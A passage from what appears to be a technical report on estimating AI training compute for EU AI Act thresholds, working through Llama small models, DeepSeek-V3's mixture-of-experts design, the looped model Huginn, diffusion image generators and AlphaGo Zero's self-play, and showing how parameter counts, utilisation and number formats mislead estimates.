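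The 3B model has 2.6 times the parameters of the 1B model but took only 24 per cent more hours. If both trained on 9 trillion tokens, the additional parameters required 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP and 90,000 hours, which is a normal utilisation of 33 per cent. At that rate, the 1B model's own operations would have taken about 56,000 hours. The other 314,000 would then be time that both runs needed regardless of model size. The runs could have spent that time running teachers, reading stored logits or waiting for data. Two models are weak evidence, though, and Meta may have trained them on different amounts of text.

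Small size alone is an unconvincing explanation, since the model in the Commission's draft was even smaller and reached 56 per cent utilisation, although on older chips. However, utilisation across Meta's own models falls steadily as they get smaller, from 35 per cent for the largest, and Meta mentions no teachers for two of them. Low utilisation and unlisted work may both have contributed. Meta could resolve the question by publishing how many tokens per second the run processed and what else the chips were doing.

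Pruning, the remaining possibility, affects what the total means but doesn't explain the hours. Meta made the 1B model by cutting parts out of the trained Llama 3.1 8B in a single step, then used distillation to recover the lost performance. The 370,000 hours can't include the parent's training, which alone took 1.46 million. Meta also did the cutting before the 1B model was trained on the 9 trillion tokens, so the parent's full network did not process them as a student.

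The parameters that survived the cut still carry over what the parent learned in training, which took about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. The Commission's rules include this inherited computation in cumulative training compute, the AI Act's wider measure. Erben and colleagues suggest counting only the largest total among the models that contributed parameters, which here would be the parent's. Adding parent and child gives 7.9 × 10^23 FLOP, within about 20 per cent of the Commission's figure for Model H. But the Commission calculated its figure from the child's GPU-hours and an assumed utilisation, without counting the parent.

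## DeepSeek-V3 and Huginn, where parameters lie idle or are reused

The parameter formula assumes that each parameter is used for one multiply-add per token. This roughly holds for the Commission's small language models, whose ranking went wrong because their token counts differed so much, but it fails for DeepSeek-V3 and Huginn. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, uses about one in 18 of its parameters for each token. Huginn, a research model from 2025, sends every token through half of its layers 32 times on average. If P is the full parameter count, the formula's result is 18 times too high for DeepSeek-V3 and about seven times too low for Huginn.

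### How a mixture-of-experts layer routes a token

In a transformer layer, attention relates each token to earlier ones, and a feed-forward network then processes each token by itself. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single feed-forward network with many smaller ones, called experts, and uses only a few of them per token. DeepSeek (2024) did this in 58 of DeepSeek-V3's 61 layers. Each of these layers has one shared expert, which processes every token, and 256 others, eight of which process any given token.

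A token reaches the layer as a list of 7,168 numbers. The router, a small set of extra parameters, holds a list of the same length for each of the 256 experts. For each expert, it multiplies the token's list by the expert's list number by number, adds up the products and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. The eight experts with the highest scores process the token, except that they may be spread across at most four machines, to limit traffic between machines. The layer weights each expert's output by its share of the eight scores. It then adds these outputs to the shared expert's output and the original list, and passes the result on.

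Each expert consists of three tables of 7,168 by 2,048 numbers, or 44 million parameters. The 257 experts in a layer hold 11.3 billion parameters, and each token uses nine experts, which hold 0.4 billion. Over all 58 layers, the experts account for 656 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters but only 23 billion of the 37 billion active ones. Every token uses the other active parameters, which are mostly in attention. Choosing a token's experts takes almost no compute, at 1.8 million multiply-adds per layer.

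An expert that isn't used for one token processes others in the same batch. For most of the training, a batch held about 63 million tokens, so an even spread would give each of the 256 experts about 2 million. Routers don't spread tokens evenly by themselves, and chips that hold rarely chosen experts then sit idle until the others finish. DeepSeek therefore added a correction to each expert's score when choosing the eight experts for a token. It lowered the correction after any batch in which the expert had too many tokens and raised it after any in which the expert had too few. DeepSeek-V3 skipped no tokens, but some mixture-of-experts models skip them when an expert is full, so even the active parameter count overstates their training compute.

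### Counting DeepSeek-V3's operations

With 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, the parameter formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25. Changing only P, to the full 671 billion parameters, raises the result to 6.0 × 10^25, six times the threshold. Erben and colleagues tell regulators to count only active parameters.

The error from this mistake has grown as developers have built sparser models. DeepSeek-V2, the company's previous model, had 236 billion parameters with 21 billion active, a ratio of 11. The ratio is 18 for DeepSeek-V3 and 21 for Reflection AI's Beam, from November 2026.

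*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), written by DeepSeek's own engineers, gives a more detailed count. Training on texts of 4,096 tokens takes 250 billion FLOP per token, compared with 222 billion by the parameter formula. The difference comes from attention, which adds about 31 billion FLOP per token, or 14 per cent, when calculated from the model's published dimensions. The usual shortcut, based on text length and the model's width, gives only 5 per cent because DeepSeek-V3's attention is nearly three times as wide as the rest of the model. At 250 billion FLOP per token, pretraining took 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

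That total omits an extra layer, which predicted the token after next during training and which users can discard. The layer contains its own experts and uses the model's output table a second time, so it adds roughly 4 per cent to the operations. The published parameter counts also leave it out.

The other item is the long-text stage, in which DeepSeek trained on texts of about 32,000 and then 128,000 tokens. The batch sizes and step counts imply about 126 billion tokens, for which the parameter formula gives 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP. Including attention at those lengths raises the figure to about 1.0 × 10^23, so the formula misses almost three-quarters of the stage's compute. This hardly affects the total, since the stage accounts for only about 3 per cent of the run's compute.

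*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses general cost formulas to predict that training DeepSeek-V3 took 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and about 2.5 million GPU-hours. DeepSeek reported 2.8 million GPU-hours. All the estimates based on computation per token fall between about 3 and 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and only the one based on the total parameter count exceeds 10^25.

### GPU-hours and the number format

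DeepSeek reports 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800 chips: 2.664 million for pretraining, 119,000 for training on long texts and 5,000 for fine-tuning. The total excludes earlier research and test runs. The H800 is a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. Zhao and colleagues' published speeds and utilisation rates imply a 16-bit peak of about 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s, the same as the H100's, and the 8-bit peak is twice that.

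Most of DeepSeek-V3's multiplications ran in 8-bit format, which was unusual for a large model at the time. An outsider who assumes 50 per cent utilisation would estimate 5.0 × 10^24 FLOP from the GPUs' peak 16-bit throughput, or 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP from their peak 8-bit throughput. The second estimate would exceed 10^25 FLOP if the outsider assumed 51 per cent utilisation.

| Figures used for DeepSeek-V3 | Estimate (FLOP) | Estimate ÷ first row |
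|---|---|---|
| Active parameters × tokens × 6 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1 |
| 250 billion FLOP per token × tokens | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1.1 |
| GPU-hours, 16-bit peak, 50% assumed | 5.0 × 10^24 | 1.5 |
| GPU-hours, 8-bit peak, 50% assumed | 9.9 × 10^24 | 3.0 |
| Total parameters × tokens × 6 | 6.0 × 10^25 | 18 |

DeepSeek-V3's chips ran at 385 × 10^12 FLOP/s, which is 39 per cent of their 16-bit peak or 19 per cent of their 8-bit peak. A utilisation rate is the actual speed divided by a peak speed, so multiplying the rate by either peak gives the right speed only if the rate was calculated from that peak.

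Zhao and colleagues state that they calculated their 39 per cent utilisation from the 16-bit peak. A reader who misses this note may take the 8-bit peak from a data sheet, because the training ran in 8-bit, and get 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP, twice the correct result. The error is hard to spot because each input is accurate. Even with the right peak, the result depends on which utilisation figure the reader uses. Zhao and colleagues also list 44 per cent, which counts attention between every pair of tokens, including later ones that a language model ignores.

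The usual assumption of 30 to 50 per cent utilisation comes mostly from 16-bit training and is too high for the 8-bit peak used here. DeepSeek kept attention and the output table, about 15 per cent of the operations, in higher precision. The chip's 8-bit circuits also keep too few digits when they add up long sums, so the software moved each partial sum to more precise circuits after every 128 products. On each chip, 20 of the 132 processing units handled communication. Measuring each operation against the peak for its own format gives an average peak of about 1,700 × 10^12 FLOP/s and utilisation of about 22 per cent.

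When a chip runs several formats that can't be separated in its logs, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak of the smallest format, and accept that this may overestimate compute. Combined with a default utilisation, this rule would triple the estimate for DeepSeek-V3. A regulator who can get the measured speed in FLOP/s doesn't need a peak. The data sheet also gives a separate peak for Nvidia's faster mode, which is for networks in which half the parameters in each small group are zero. Erben and colleagues note that using this peak for an ordinary network inflates the estimate.

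Lower precision reduces the resources each operation needs but not the number of operations, and the European Commission counts an operation the same in every format. Erben and colleagues overlook this distinction in discussing BitNet, an experimental design that stores each parameter in about one bit so that the chip can add instead of multiplying. They suggest that the 6 in the parameter formula could fall to 0.16 for such a model, which they calculate by dividing 6 by 38, the factor by which the energy per operation falls. But the chip still performs one addition for each parameter, so removing the multiplications can at most halve the count. Their general advice, to count the operations the chip actually performs, gives a better answer than their example.

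DeepSeek may have calculated its GPU-hours rather than measured them. The 2.664 million hours for pretraining are exactly 14.8 times the 180,000 hours that DeepSeek gives for each trillion tokens. If the company multiplied a typical speed by the number of tokens, the total leaves out restarts and other lost time. Utilisation also suggests this, since 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP over those hours comes to 39 per cent, the same as the steady rate, whereas Llama's GPU-hours included about a tenth more time than its steady speed required.

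### Less compute than Llama, similar or better scores

DeepSeek-V3 has 1.7 times as many parameters as Llama 3.1 405B and trained on about as many tokens, but it took less than a tenth of the compute and about a tenth of the GPU-hours. These savings match only because DeepSeek's chips, running mostly in 8-bit, did roughly as much useful work per hour as Meta's did in 16-bit. Mixture-of-experts models spend extra time moving tokens between chips. For DeepSeek-V3, this communication initially took about as long as the computation, so DeepSeek rearranged the work to overlap the two.

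In DeepSeek's own tests, DeepSeek-V3 was the strongest openly available pretrained model, ahead of Llama 3.1 405B. It therefore did at least as well with training compute at a third of the 10^25 threshold as Llama did at nearly four times the threshold. Both compute figures are accurate to well within a factor of two, so measurement error doesn't explain the result. DeepSeek used better methods, including its mixture-of-experts design.

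### Huginn, which uses the same layers 32 times

Looped models, by contrast, do more arithmetic with fewer parameters. Huginn, the model built in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025), has eight layers. The first two turn the text into an internal representation. The next four form a loop that starts from random numbers and, on each pass, revises them using that representation. The last two turn the result into a prediction. With 32 passes through the loop, a token goes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers.

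Geiping and colleagues randomly varied the number of passes through the loop during training, with an average of about 32 and occasional much higher values. The average is enough to calculate the compute for the forward pass, since each extra pass through the loop adds the same number of operations. To save memory and time, the backward pass covered only the last eight passes through the loop, regardless of the total, so the earlier ones used 2 FLOP per parameter instead of 6.

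| Part of Huginn | Parameters (billions) | Forward uses per token | Backward uses per token | FLOP per token (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First and last layers | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Looped layers | 1.5 | 32 | 8 | 144 |
| Vocabulary table | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 3.5 | | | 156 |

Huginn trained on 795 billion tokens at 156 billion FLOP per token, for a total of 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP. Putting its 3.5 billion parameters into the usual formula gives 1.7 × 10^22, which is too low by a factor of more than seven. Counting the looped parameters 32 times gives an effective 50 billion parameters and raises the estimate to 2.4 × 10^23. This is nearly twice the actual total because three-quarters of the passes through the loop had no backward pass. With the effective parameter count, the formula's multiplier should be about 3 instead of 6.

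Geiping and colleagues compare the training compute to that of a transformer with 32 billion parameters, which is 192 billion FLOP per token. Their figure probably includes attention and recomputation. To save more memory, their software recomputed the last eight passes during the backward pass. That adds 24 billion FLOP per token, and attention adds about 5 per cent, bringing the total to about 190 billion.

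The hardware figures give a slightly higher number. Geiping and colleagues report 52 to 64 × 10^12 FLOP/s on each of 4,096 AMD chips and 1 to 1.2 million tokens per second, which implies 210 to 220 billion FLOP per token. Rounding in the token rate could account for part of the difference. For this model, chip time is a safer starting point for an outsider than the parameter count. The run took 21 sessions of up to 12 hours each, which at 30 per cent of the nominal peak would come to at most 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP. That is within a factor of two of the detailed count and much closer to it than the estimate from the ordinary parameter formula.

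Even so, Huginn's utilisation is as easy to misread as DeepSeek-V3's. Geiping and colleagues report 41 to 51 per cent of 125 × 10^12 FLOP/s per chip, the highest speed they could measure on their system. That is 27 to 33 per cent of AMD's nominal peak of 192 × 10^12 per chip. AMD sells the chips in pairs, on a card with a peak of 383 × 10^12. Multiplying the card's peak by the published percentages and by the number of chips, 4,096, would overestimate the compute threefold.

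The team also trained a twin of Huginn with the same number of parameters but only one pass through the loop. After 180 billion tokens each, the two models would look identical in a table of parameters and tokens, but the looped model had taken about seven times as much compute. It solved 9 per cent of a set of grade-school maths problems under strict marking, against 2 per cent for the twin. The relative gain was smaller on science questions that mostly require recall, where the looped model scored 81 per cent and the twin 73.

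Huginn's compute is a rough guide to how its ability compares with that of other developers' models. Geiping and colleagues found it broadly comparable to OLMo-7B, an open model with twice the parameters, trained on three times the tokens. The parameter formula gives 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP for OLMo-7B. A later version of OLMo-7B took about 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP and scored 47 per cent on a test of academic knowledge, where Huginn scored 31. Geiping and colleagues trained Huginn on an experimental mix of data and had only enough computer time for one large run, so the comparison may understate what looped models can do.

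### Rankings that reverse

The problem was known before either model existed. Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues (2021), in *The Efficiency Misnomer*, compared three designs on 64 of Google's TPU chips: the standard transformer; the Universal Transformer, which reuses the same parameters from layer to layer, as Huginn's loop does; and the Switch Transformer, a mixture-of-experts model. They plotted quality separately against parameters, FLOP and speed.

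The Universal Transformer was close to the best available trade-off when models were compared by parameter count, and the Switch Transformer fell short, but the order reversed when they were compared by FLOP or speed. A researcher deciding which design to scale up could therefore have reached opposite conclusions from the same experiments. Dehghani and colleagues called parameter count the "most problematic" of the common measures when used alone, and they also objected to the practice of making comparisons "fair" by giving every model the same number of parameters. A mixture-of-experts model will usually do worse in such a comparison because it does far less computation than a dense model of equal size.

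Their examples also include models without loops or experts. Some translation models have one stack of layers that processes the input and another that generates the output. A model with a single stack of the same total depth has about as many parameters but needs twice the compute, because every token passes through all of its layers. Models that process text letter by letter don't need a large vocabulary table. Developers of one such model enlarged its layers to restore the parameter count, which slowed it down considerably because the larger layers required much more computation than the table had.

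Comparing models by FLOP can also give a different result from comparing them by speed. Dehghani and colleagues enlarged an image-recognition model by adding layers or by widening the existing ones. A 48-layer version and a wide version had similar parameter counts and FLOP, and the deeper one looked more efficient by those measures. It had no clear advantage when measured by speed, because a chip must run layers one after another but can do the work within a wide layer in parallel. They recommend publishing all the measures together. They also found that the measures mostly agree within a single family of models, so parameter counts are usually adequate for comparing dense models of one design trained on the same data.

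### What a parameter count does measure

Dehghani and colleagues accept parameter count as a useful guide to whether a model fits in memory. All the parameters must be counted, even those that are idle for most tokens, because the router may choose any expert for the next token. In 8-bit format, DeepSeek-V3's parameters take up 671 gigabytes, which is more than eight 80-gigabyte chips can hold. The 37 billion active parameters alone would fit on one. Llama 3.1 405B needs 405 gigabytes in the same format, so DeepSeek-V3 needs much more memory to run, although it took far less compute to train.

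Outsiders can also check the total, because anyone who downloads a model can count its parameters exactly. The accompanying code shows how many of them each token uses. But outsiders rely on the developer to publish the number of training tokens, the GPU-hours and the utilisation.

The amount of hardware a developer uses depends on speed and the number of users as well as on memory. DeepSeek runs its service in units of at least 32 chips for reading users' text and 320 for writing replies, with a single expert on each of the 320. Zhao and colleagues describe software that runs the complete model at nearly 20 tokens per second on a server costing about $10,000, with one consumer graphics card. This is practical for a single user because each token needs only a small part of the model.

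Besides its parameters, a model generating text keeps in memory a cache of intermediate results for every earlier token, to avoid recalculating them. DeepSeek-V3 compresses this cache to 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama 3.1 405B. For a text of 128,000 tokens, that is about 9 gigabytes compared with 66, so a long text narrows the gap between the two models' memory needs. During training, the intermediate results for the backward pass take up further memory, and sharing parameters between layers does not reduce it.

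In a looped model, the cache can take up more memory than the parameters. According to *LoopCoder-v2* (2026), standard software stores a separate set of results for each pass through the loop, so the cache grows with the number of passes. Huginn's parameters take up 7 gigabytes in 16-bit format. With 32 passes, its cache for one text of 4,096 tokens would take up about 11 gigabytes. Geiping and colleagues found that the model could keep the results of only four passes at a time, overwriting the older ones, with no significant change in its score on a conversation test. That would cut the cache to under 2 gigabytes.

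## Image generators and their accelerator days, image sizes and sampling steps

Huginn repeats its layers in both training and use. A diffusion model, the usual kind of image generator, runs its whole network dozens or hundreds of times to make one picture, but only once for each training example. Developers call the repeated runs sampling steps and often report their number beside the model's scores. More steps increase the compute needed to make a picture, but they affect training compute only when a developer runs a generator as part of the training.

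### One pass to train, hundreds to generate

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, describe how they trained OpenAI's ADM on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. For each example, the software picks a photograph x₀, a noise level t out of 1,000 and a set of random numbers ε, and mixes them in a single calculation:

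x_t = √ᾱ_t × x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) × ε

The factor ᾱ_t is close to 1 at the lowest noise level and close to 0 at the highest. The network receives the mixture and the noise level and predicts ε. The formula gives the mixture at any noise level directly, without adding noise in stages, so each example takes one forward and one backward pass.

To generate a picture, the software starts from pure noise. At each step the network predicts the noise and the software removes part of it, so each step needs the result of the one before. ADM can make a picture in 25 steps or 250 with the same trained parameters. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) lists the same training compute for both settings, 962 days on a V100 chip, but speeds on an A100 of 0.7 pictures per second with 25 steps and 0.07 with 250. The extra steps improve ADM's FID,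 which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures, from 5.58 to 4.59 (lower is better).

Dhariwal and Nichol's list of training settings also includes 1,000 "diffusion steps", the number of noise levels that training chooses from. ADM's training compute was about 3.4 × 10^21 FLOP. Multiplying it by the number of diffusion steps would wrongly give 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, about as much as was used to train DeepSeek-V3.

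A generator that needs only one pass can still take a lot of training. *High Fidelity Image Synthesis With Deep VAEs In Latent Space* (2023) describes a one-pass deep VAE that makes pictures 20 times faster than a diffusion model using 50 steps. The paper puts its training at about 174 V100-days, including the network that compresses the pictures. On the same basis, one of Rombach and colleagues' diffusion models took about 145 V100-days, and it needs 200 steps per picture.

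### When sampling is part of training

Developers can speed up a diffusion model by distillation, which Meta also used for its small Llama models. A student model learns to produce in a few sampling steps what its teacher produces in many, and running the teacher during training adds to the compute. *Latent Consistency Models* (2023) covers several such methods, including consistency models, which developers can distil from a finished diffusion model or train from scratch.

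The student's step count is still a poor guide to its training compute, which depends on how many teacher passes each example requires. A student that starts from its teacher's parameters also relies on the computation used to train the teacher. A model that needs four sampling steps can therefore have taken more computation to produce than one that needs 50.

The number of sampling steps also affects how much compute a developer needs to train a model on generated pictures. *StableRep* (2023) describes image-recognition models trained on the output of Stable Diffusion 1.5, with 50 sampling steps per picture. Generating the pictures was the slowest part of the work. Every ten million took 512 V100s about 13 hours, or roughly 280 V100-days. Using 25 steps would have cut this by about half.

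### ADM's 916 V100-days

ADM's 962 V100-days include 46 spent on a separate classifier that steers the generator towards the requested kind of object. Dhariwal and Nichol publish enough to convert the other 916 into FLOP. They take the V100's 16-bit peak as 120 × 10^12 FLOP/s. At that speed one chip could train on 17.9 images per second, so each image takes 6.7 × 10^12 FLOP. The run made 1.98 million updates with 256 images each, for a total of 507 million images and 3.4 × 10^21 FLOP.

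Each chip processed 6.4 pictures per second, which is 36 per cent of the maximum. At that speed 507 million pictures take 917 V100-days. Dhariwal and Nichol therefore probably calculated the V100-days from the speed instead of logging them, so the hardware formula can't confirm the count. Before they optimised their software, it processed only 4.4 pictures per second, and the same training would have taken 1,333 V100-days.

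On its own, 916 V100-days could mean anything from 1.7 to 3.9 × 10^21 FLOP, because utilisation varied from 18 to 41 per cent across the models and software versions that Dhariwal and Nichol timed. NVIDIA states that the V100's 16-bit matrix circuits have eight times the throughput of its ordinary 32-bit ones, so if the number format were also unknown, the lower end would fall to 2.1 × 10^20 FLOP, an eighteenth of the upper end.

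The parameter formula doesn't help with ADM, which is mostly convolutional and has no tokens to count. ADM uses each of its 554 million parameters about 2,000 times per picture on average. Treating a picture as one token therefore makes the formula's result about 2,000 times too low, while treating each of its 65,536 pixels as a token makes the result more than 30 times too high.

### The same parameters with sixteen times the operations

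Image generators built on transformers have tokens. *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (Peebles and Xie, 2022) introduced the diffusion transformer, or DiT, which the textbook *Generative Models* (2026) describes as a dominant design. A separate, pretrained network compresses a 256 × 256 pixel image into a 32 × 32 grid. DiT cuts this grid into square patches and treats each patch as a token. Halving the side of a patch quadruples the number of tokens. All the tokens pass through the same layers, so the number of operations rises about fourfold while the parameter count barely changes.

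Peebles and Xie trained their largest design, XL, with three patch sizes:

| Model | Tokens per picture | Parameters (millions) | Printed "Gflops" per forward pass | FID after 400,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XL/8 | 16 | 676 | 7.39 | 106 |
| XL/4 | 64 | 675 | 29.05 | 43 |
| XL/2 | 256 | 675 | 118.64 | 19 |

XL/2 does 16 times as many operations as XL/8 and makes far better pictures, although their parameter counts are about the same. Larger pictures also increase the number of operations with little change in the parameter count. At 512 × 512 pixels, XL/2 processes 1,024 tokens and its printed figure rises to 524.6 Gflops. Peebles and Xie trained the 512 × 512 version for 3 million updates and the smaller-picture version for 7 million, yet the 512 × 512 version took 1.9 times as much training compute. They write that parameter counts "can be poor proxies for the complexity of image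 models" because the counts do not account for resolution.

Peebles and Xie conclude that operations are the key to quality, and much of their evidence supports this. Two of their smaller models have 33 million and 130 million parameters but take a similar number of operations (6.1 and 5.6 reported Gflops), and both reached an FID of 68.4. But XL/8 takes more operations than either and scored a worse FID of 106, so a very coarse patch seems to limit quality in a way extra layers can't make up for.

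Adding sampling steps didn't make up for a smaller network. L/2, the second-largest design, used five times as much computation per picture with 1,000 steps as XL/2 did with 128, but XL/2 still had the better FID, at 23.7 against 25.9.

### A multiply-add counted as one operation

The printed Gflops are half the number of FLOP, because Peebles and Xie counted each multiply-add once. Their paper doesn't explain this, but a reader can check it by rebuilding the figure for XL/2 from its 28 layers, each 1,152 numbers wide:

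| Part of one XL/2 layer | Calculation | Multiply-adds (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters that every token uses | 12 × 1,152² × 256 | 4.077 |
| Attention between all pairs of tokens | 2 × 256² × 1,152 | 0.151 |
| Parameters used once per picture | 6 × 1,152² | 0.008 |
| Total | | 4.236 |

The 28 layers of XL/2 take 118.60 billion multiply-adds in a forward pass, and the input and output stages bring the total to 118.62 billion. The published figure is 118.64 Gflops. At two FLOP per multiply-add, the forward pass takes 237 billion FLOP.

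ADM provides a second check. Peebles and Xie list it at 1,120 Gflops per forward pass. Dhariwal and Nichol's figures imply 6.7 × 10^12 FLOP for a forward and a backward pass together. The forward pass is about a third of that, or 2.2 × 10^12 FLOP, which is about twice Peebles and Xie's figure.

Peebles and Xie use the same convention for every model, so comparisons within their paper are unaffected, but their training totals are about half what they should be. They estimate training compute by multiplying the printed Gflops by the number of pictures, then by three to allow for the backward pass. For XL/2's longest run, with 1.79 billion pictures, this gives 6.4 × 10^20 FLOP, but the correct figure is 1.3 × 10^21. This error is larger than the typical difference that Epoch AI found between its two estimation methods.

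The parameter formula instead overestimates the compute, giving 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP for the same run at 256 tokens per picture, about 1.5 times the correct figure. This is because a third of XL/2's parameters, which supply the layers with the noise level and the kind of object to draw, are used once per picture rather than once per token. Peebles and Xie also trained a version without these parameters. It has 449 million parameters instead of 675 million but takes slightly more operations, because it receives the same information in the form of two additional tokens.

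Training XL/2 on one picture takes 7.1 × 10^11 FLOP, while generating one takes 1.2 × 10^14. The second figure is for 250 sampling steps, the number Peebles and Xie used for their scores, with classifier-free guidance, a common technique that runs the network twice per step, once with the requested object and once without it. Generating about 11 million pictures this way takes as much computation as the whole training run.

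### Converting one chip's days into another's

Rombach and colleagues trained on A100s and converted their A100-days into V100-days to compare their training compute with ADM's. They assumed that an A100 is 2.2 times as fast as a V100. That factor comes from an NVIDIA post promoting TF32, the A100's faster substitute for 32-bit arithmetic, but Dhariwal and Nichol trained ADM in 16-bit precision.

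The factor depends on the number format and the model. *A100 vs V100 Deep Learning Benchmarks*, by the GPU server company Lambda, also gives 2.2 for image networks in 32-bit, but only 1.6 when they train mostly in 16-bit. For language models, the factors are 3.4 and 2.6 respectively. NVIDIA reports speedups of two to six times for various programs in 32-bit. *StableRep* reports 2.3 seconds per picture on a V100 and 0.8 on an A100, a factor of 2.9. Rombach and colleagues list 271 V100-days for LDM-4, their best ImageNet model, which is about 123 A100-days before conversion. With factors from 1.6 to 2.9, the same training could appear in the table as about 200 to 350 V100-days.

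Dhariwal and Nichol assumed that two days on one core of Google's TPU v3 chip equal one V100-day. The 2023 paper on single-pass generation converted its TPU time at the same rate. Peebles and Xie report 5.7 updates per second on 256 cores. At that speed, XL/2's 7 million updates took about 14 days, or 1,820 V100-days at the same conversion rate.

| Model | V100-days | Training compute (FLOP) | FLOP per V100-day | Best FID |
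|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADM | 916 | 3.4 × 10^21 | 3.7 × 10^18 | 4.59 |
| LDM-4 | 271 | 1.3 × 10^20 | 4.9 × 10^17 | 3.60 |
| DiT-XL/2 | 1,820 | 1.3 × 10^21 | 7.0 × 10^17 | 2.27 |

Measured in V100-days, DiT-XL/2 took twice as much training as ADM, but it used less than half as many operations. Each TPU core performed about 4 × 10^12 FLOP/s on DiT, a tenth of a V100's rate on ADM, so counting two TPU cores as one V100 was wrong by a factor of five for this pair of models.

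Training LDM-4 took 3.4 times fewer V100-days than training ADM and about 26 times fewer operations. Its A100 ran at only about 12 × 10^12 FLOP/s, or 4 per cent of the 16-bit peak. The operation count covers only the diffusion network, so the uncounted work of compressing the training images could explain some of the low speed. Rombach and colleagues list the training of the compression network separately, at 29 V100-days.

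The last column of the table also shows that computation is only loosely related to quality when designs differ. ADM took the most operations and has the worst score of the three. LDM-4 and DiT-XL/2 work on compressed images, so they use much less computation on fine detail that viewers barely notice.

### Model B, the image generator in the Commission's annex

The European Commission converted accelerator time in the same way for Model B, the only image generator among the eight small models in its annex. It multiplied 200,000 hours on A100 chips by a peak of 300 × 10^12 FLOP/s and an assumed utilisation of 50 per cent to get 1.08 × 10^23 FLOP, which the annex rounds to 10^23. The Commission's 10^23 criterion also covers text-to-image models, and the unrounded figure exceeds that threshold by 8 per cent. Model B would fall below the threshold at any utilisation under 46 per cent. Dhariwal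 and Nichol reached at most 41 per cent after optimising their software.

Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card* lists 200,000 hours on the same type of A100, so Model B is probably Stable Diffusion 2. But the hours appear under a heading that refers to version 1, and the card doesn't specify which of the five downloadable versions of Stable Diffusion 2 they cover.

The card also gives the number of updates and the number of pictures per update, figures the Commission did not use. The base model was trained for 550,000 updates on pictures of 256 × 256 pixels and 850,000 on pictures of 512 × 512, with 2,048 pictures per update, or 2.9 billion pictures in total. If each had taken as many operations as it would in ADM, the total would be 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP. This is a generous upper limit, because ADM works on full-size pictures and Stable Diffusion on compressed ones. Adding the other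 four versions, calculated the same way, brings the total to about 8 × 10^22 FLOP, still below the criterion.

Rombach and colleagues' models allow a closer estimate, since two of them use compressed grids of the same sizes as Stable Diffusion 2. These two have about 400 million parameters each and take 57 and 104 billion multiply-adds per forward pass. Scaling these figures up to Model B's 1 billion parameters gives roughly 4 × 10^21 FLOP for the base model, less than a twentieth of the Commission's figure. The estimate is rough, and it omits the networks that compress the pictures and process their captions. If the chips ran no faster than LDM-4's did, 200,000 hours would come to at most 9 × 10^21 FLOP, which is also far below the Commission's figure.

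Model B is therefore probably well below 10^23 FLOP. As with Model H, the assumed utilisation seems to have been far too high.

### Figures in two recent papers

*MPDiT* (2026), which builds on DiT, reports Gflops and the number of passes through the training data. Readers can calculate training compute from these figures once they have checked how the paper counts a multiply-add. A single token count would not be enough, because most of the model's layers process 64 tokens per image and only the last six process 256. In a network with DiT-XL's 28 layers, this would require nearly 60 per cent less computation than processing 256 tokens in every layer, which is consistent with the paper's report that its largest model generates images more than twice as fast as DiT-XL/2.

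In *Fractional Diffusion Bridge Models* (2025), fine-tuning took 12 A100-hours for a DiT with 130 million parameters and 43 A100-hours for one with 458 million. The larger model has 3.5 times the parameters, took 3.6 times as long and, by Peebles and Xie's figures, needs 3.5 times the operations per picture. These ratios are close because both models use the same design, patch size and type of chip. At 30 to 50 per cent of the A100's 16-bit peak, the 12 hours would come to between 4 and 7 × 10^18 FLOP.

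## AlphaGo Zero and reinforcement learning, where most computation can go into producing training data

A diffusion model learns mostly from pictures that already exist, so most of its training compute goes into updating its parameters. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind published in 2017, learned only from games it played against itself. Playing those games took several hundred times as many operations as learning from them. Language models also produce their own training data in reinforcement learning, but the ratio is usually much smaller.

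### How the program chooses a move

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo Zero's convolutional network. For any position, the network gives each possible move a probability and estimates who will win. Before each move, the program explores possible continuations in a tree search of 1,600 simulations.

Each simulation starts from the current position and follows moves already in the tree, always taking the one with the highest Q + U. Q is the average result of earlier simulations that went through the move. U is a bonus for moves that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried:

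U = c × p × √M / (1 + N)

Here p is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of times the search has tried that move, M is the total number of tries across all moves from that position, and c is a constant. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it in one forward pass, and the program updates the averages along the path. After the last simulation, the program plays a move that the search tried often.

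When the game ends, the program stores each position with the search's move probabilities and the winner. Training then adjusts the network to predict both. The improved network makes the next searches stronger, and the games played with them become the next training data. Producing one stored position takes up to 1,600 forward passes, while training on it once takes a forward and a backward pass, which together use about as much computation as three forward passes.

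### Counting AlphaGo Zero's operations

DeepMind's first run lasted about three days and produced 4.9 million games. Silver and colleagues don't give the average length of a game. If it was 200 moves, then at 1,600 simulations per move, self-play took about 1.6 trillion forward passes.

The run made 700,000 updates on 2,048 positions each, or 1.4 billion positions including repeats. If each position took as much computation as three forward passes, the updates were equivalent to 4.3 billion forward passes. Self-play therefore took about 365 times as much computation as the updates.

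Nearly all the computation in a forward pass is in 38 convolutions, each with 590,000 parameters. Each convolution uses every one of its parameters at all 361 points of the board, so one pass takes about 8.1 billion multiply-adds, or 1.6 × 10^10 FLOP.

| Part of the three-day run | Forward passes, or equivalent | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 1.6 trillion | 2.5 × 10^22 |
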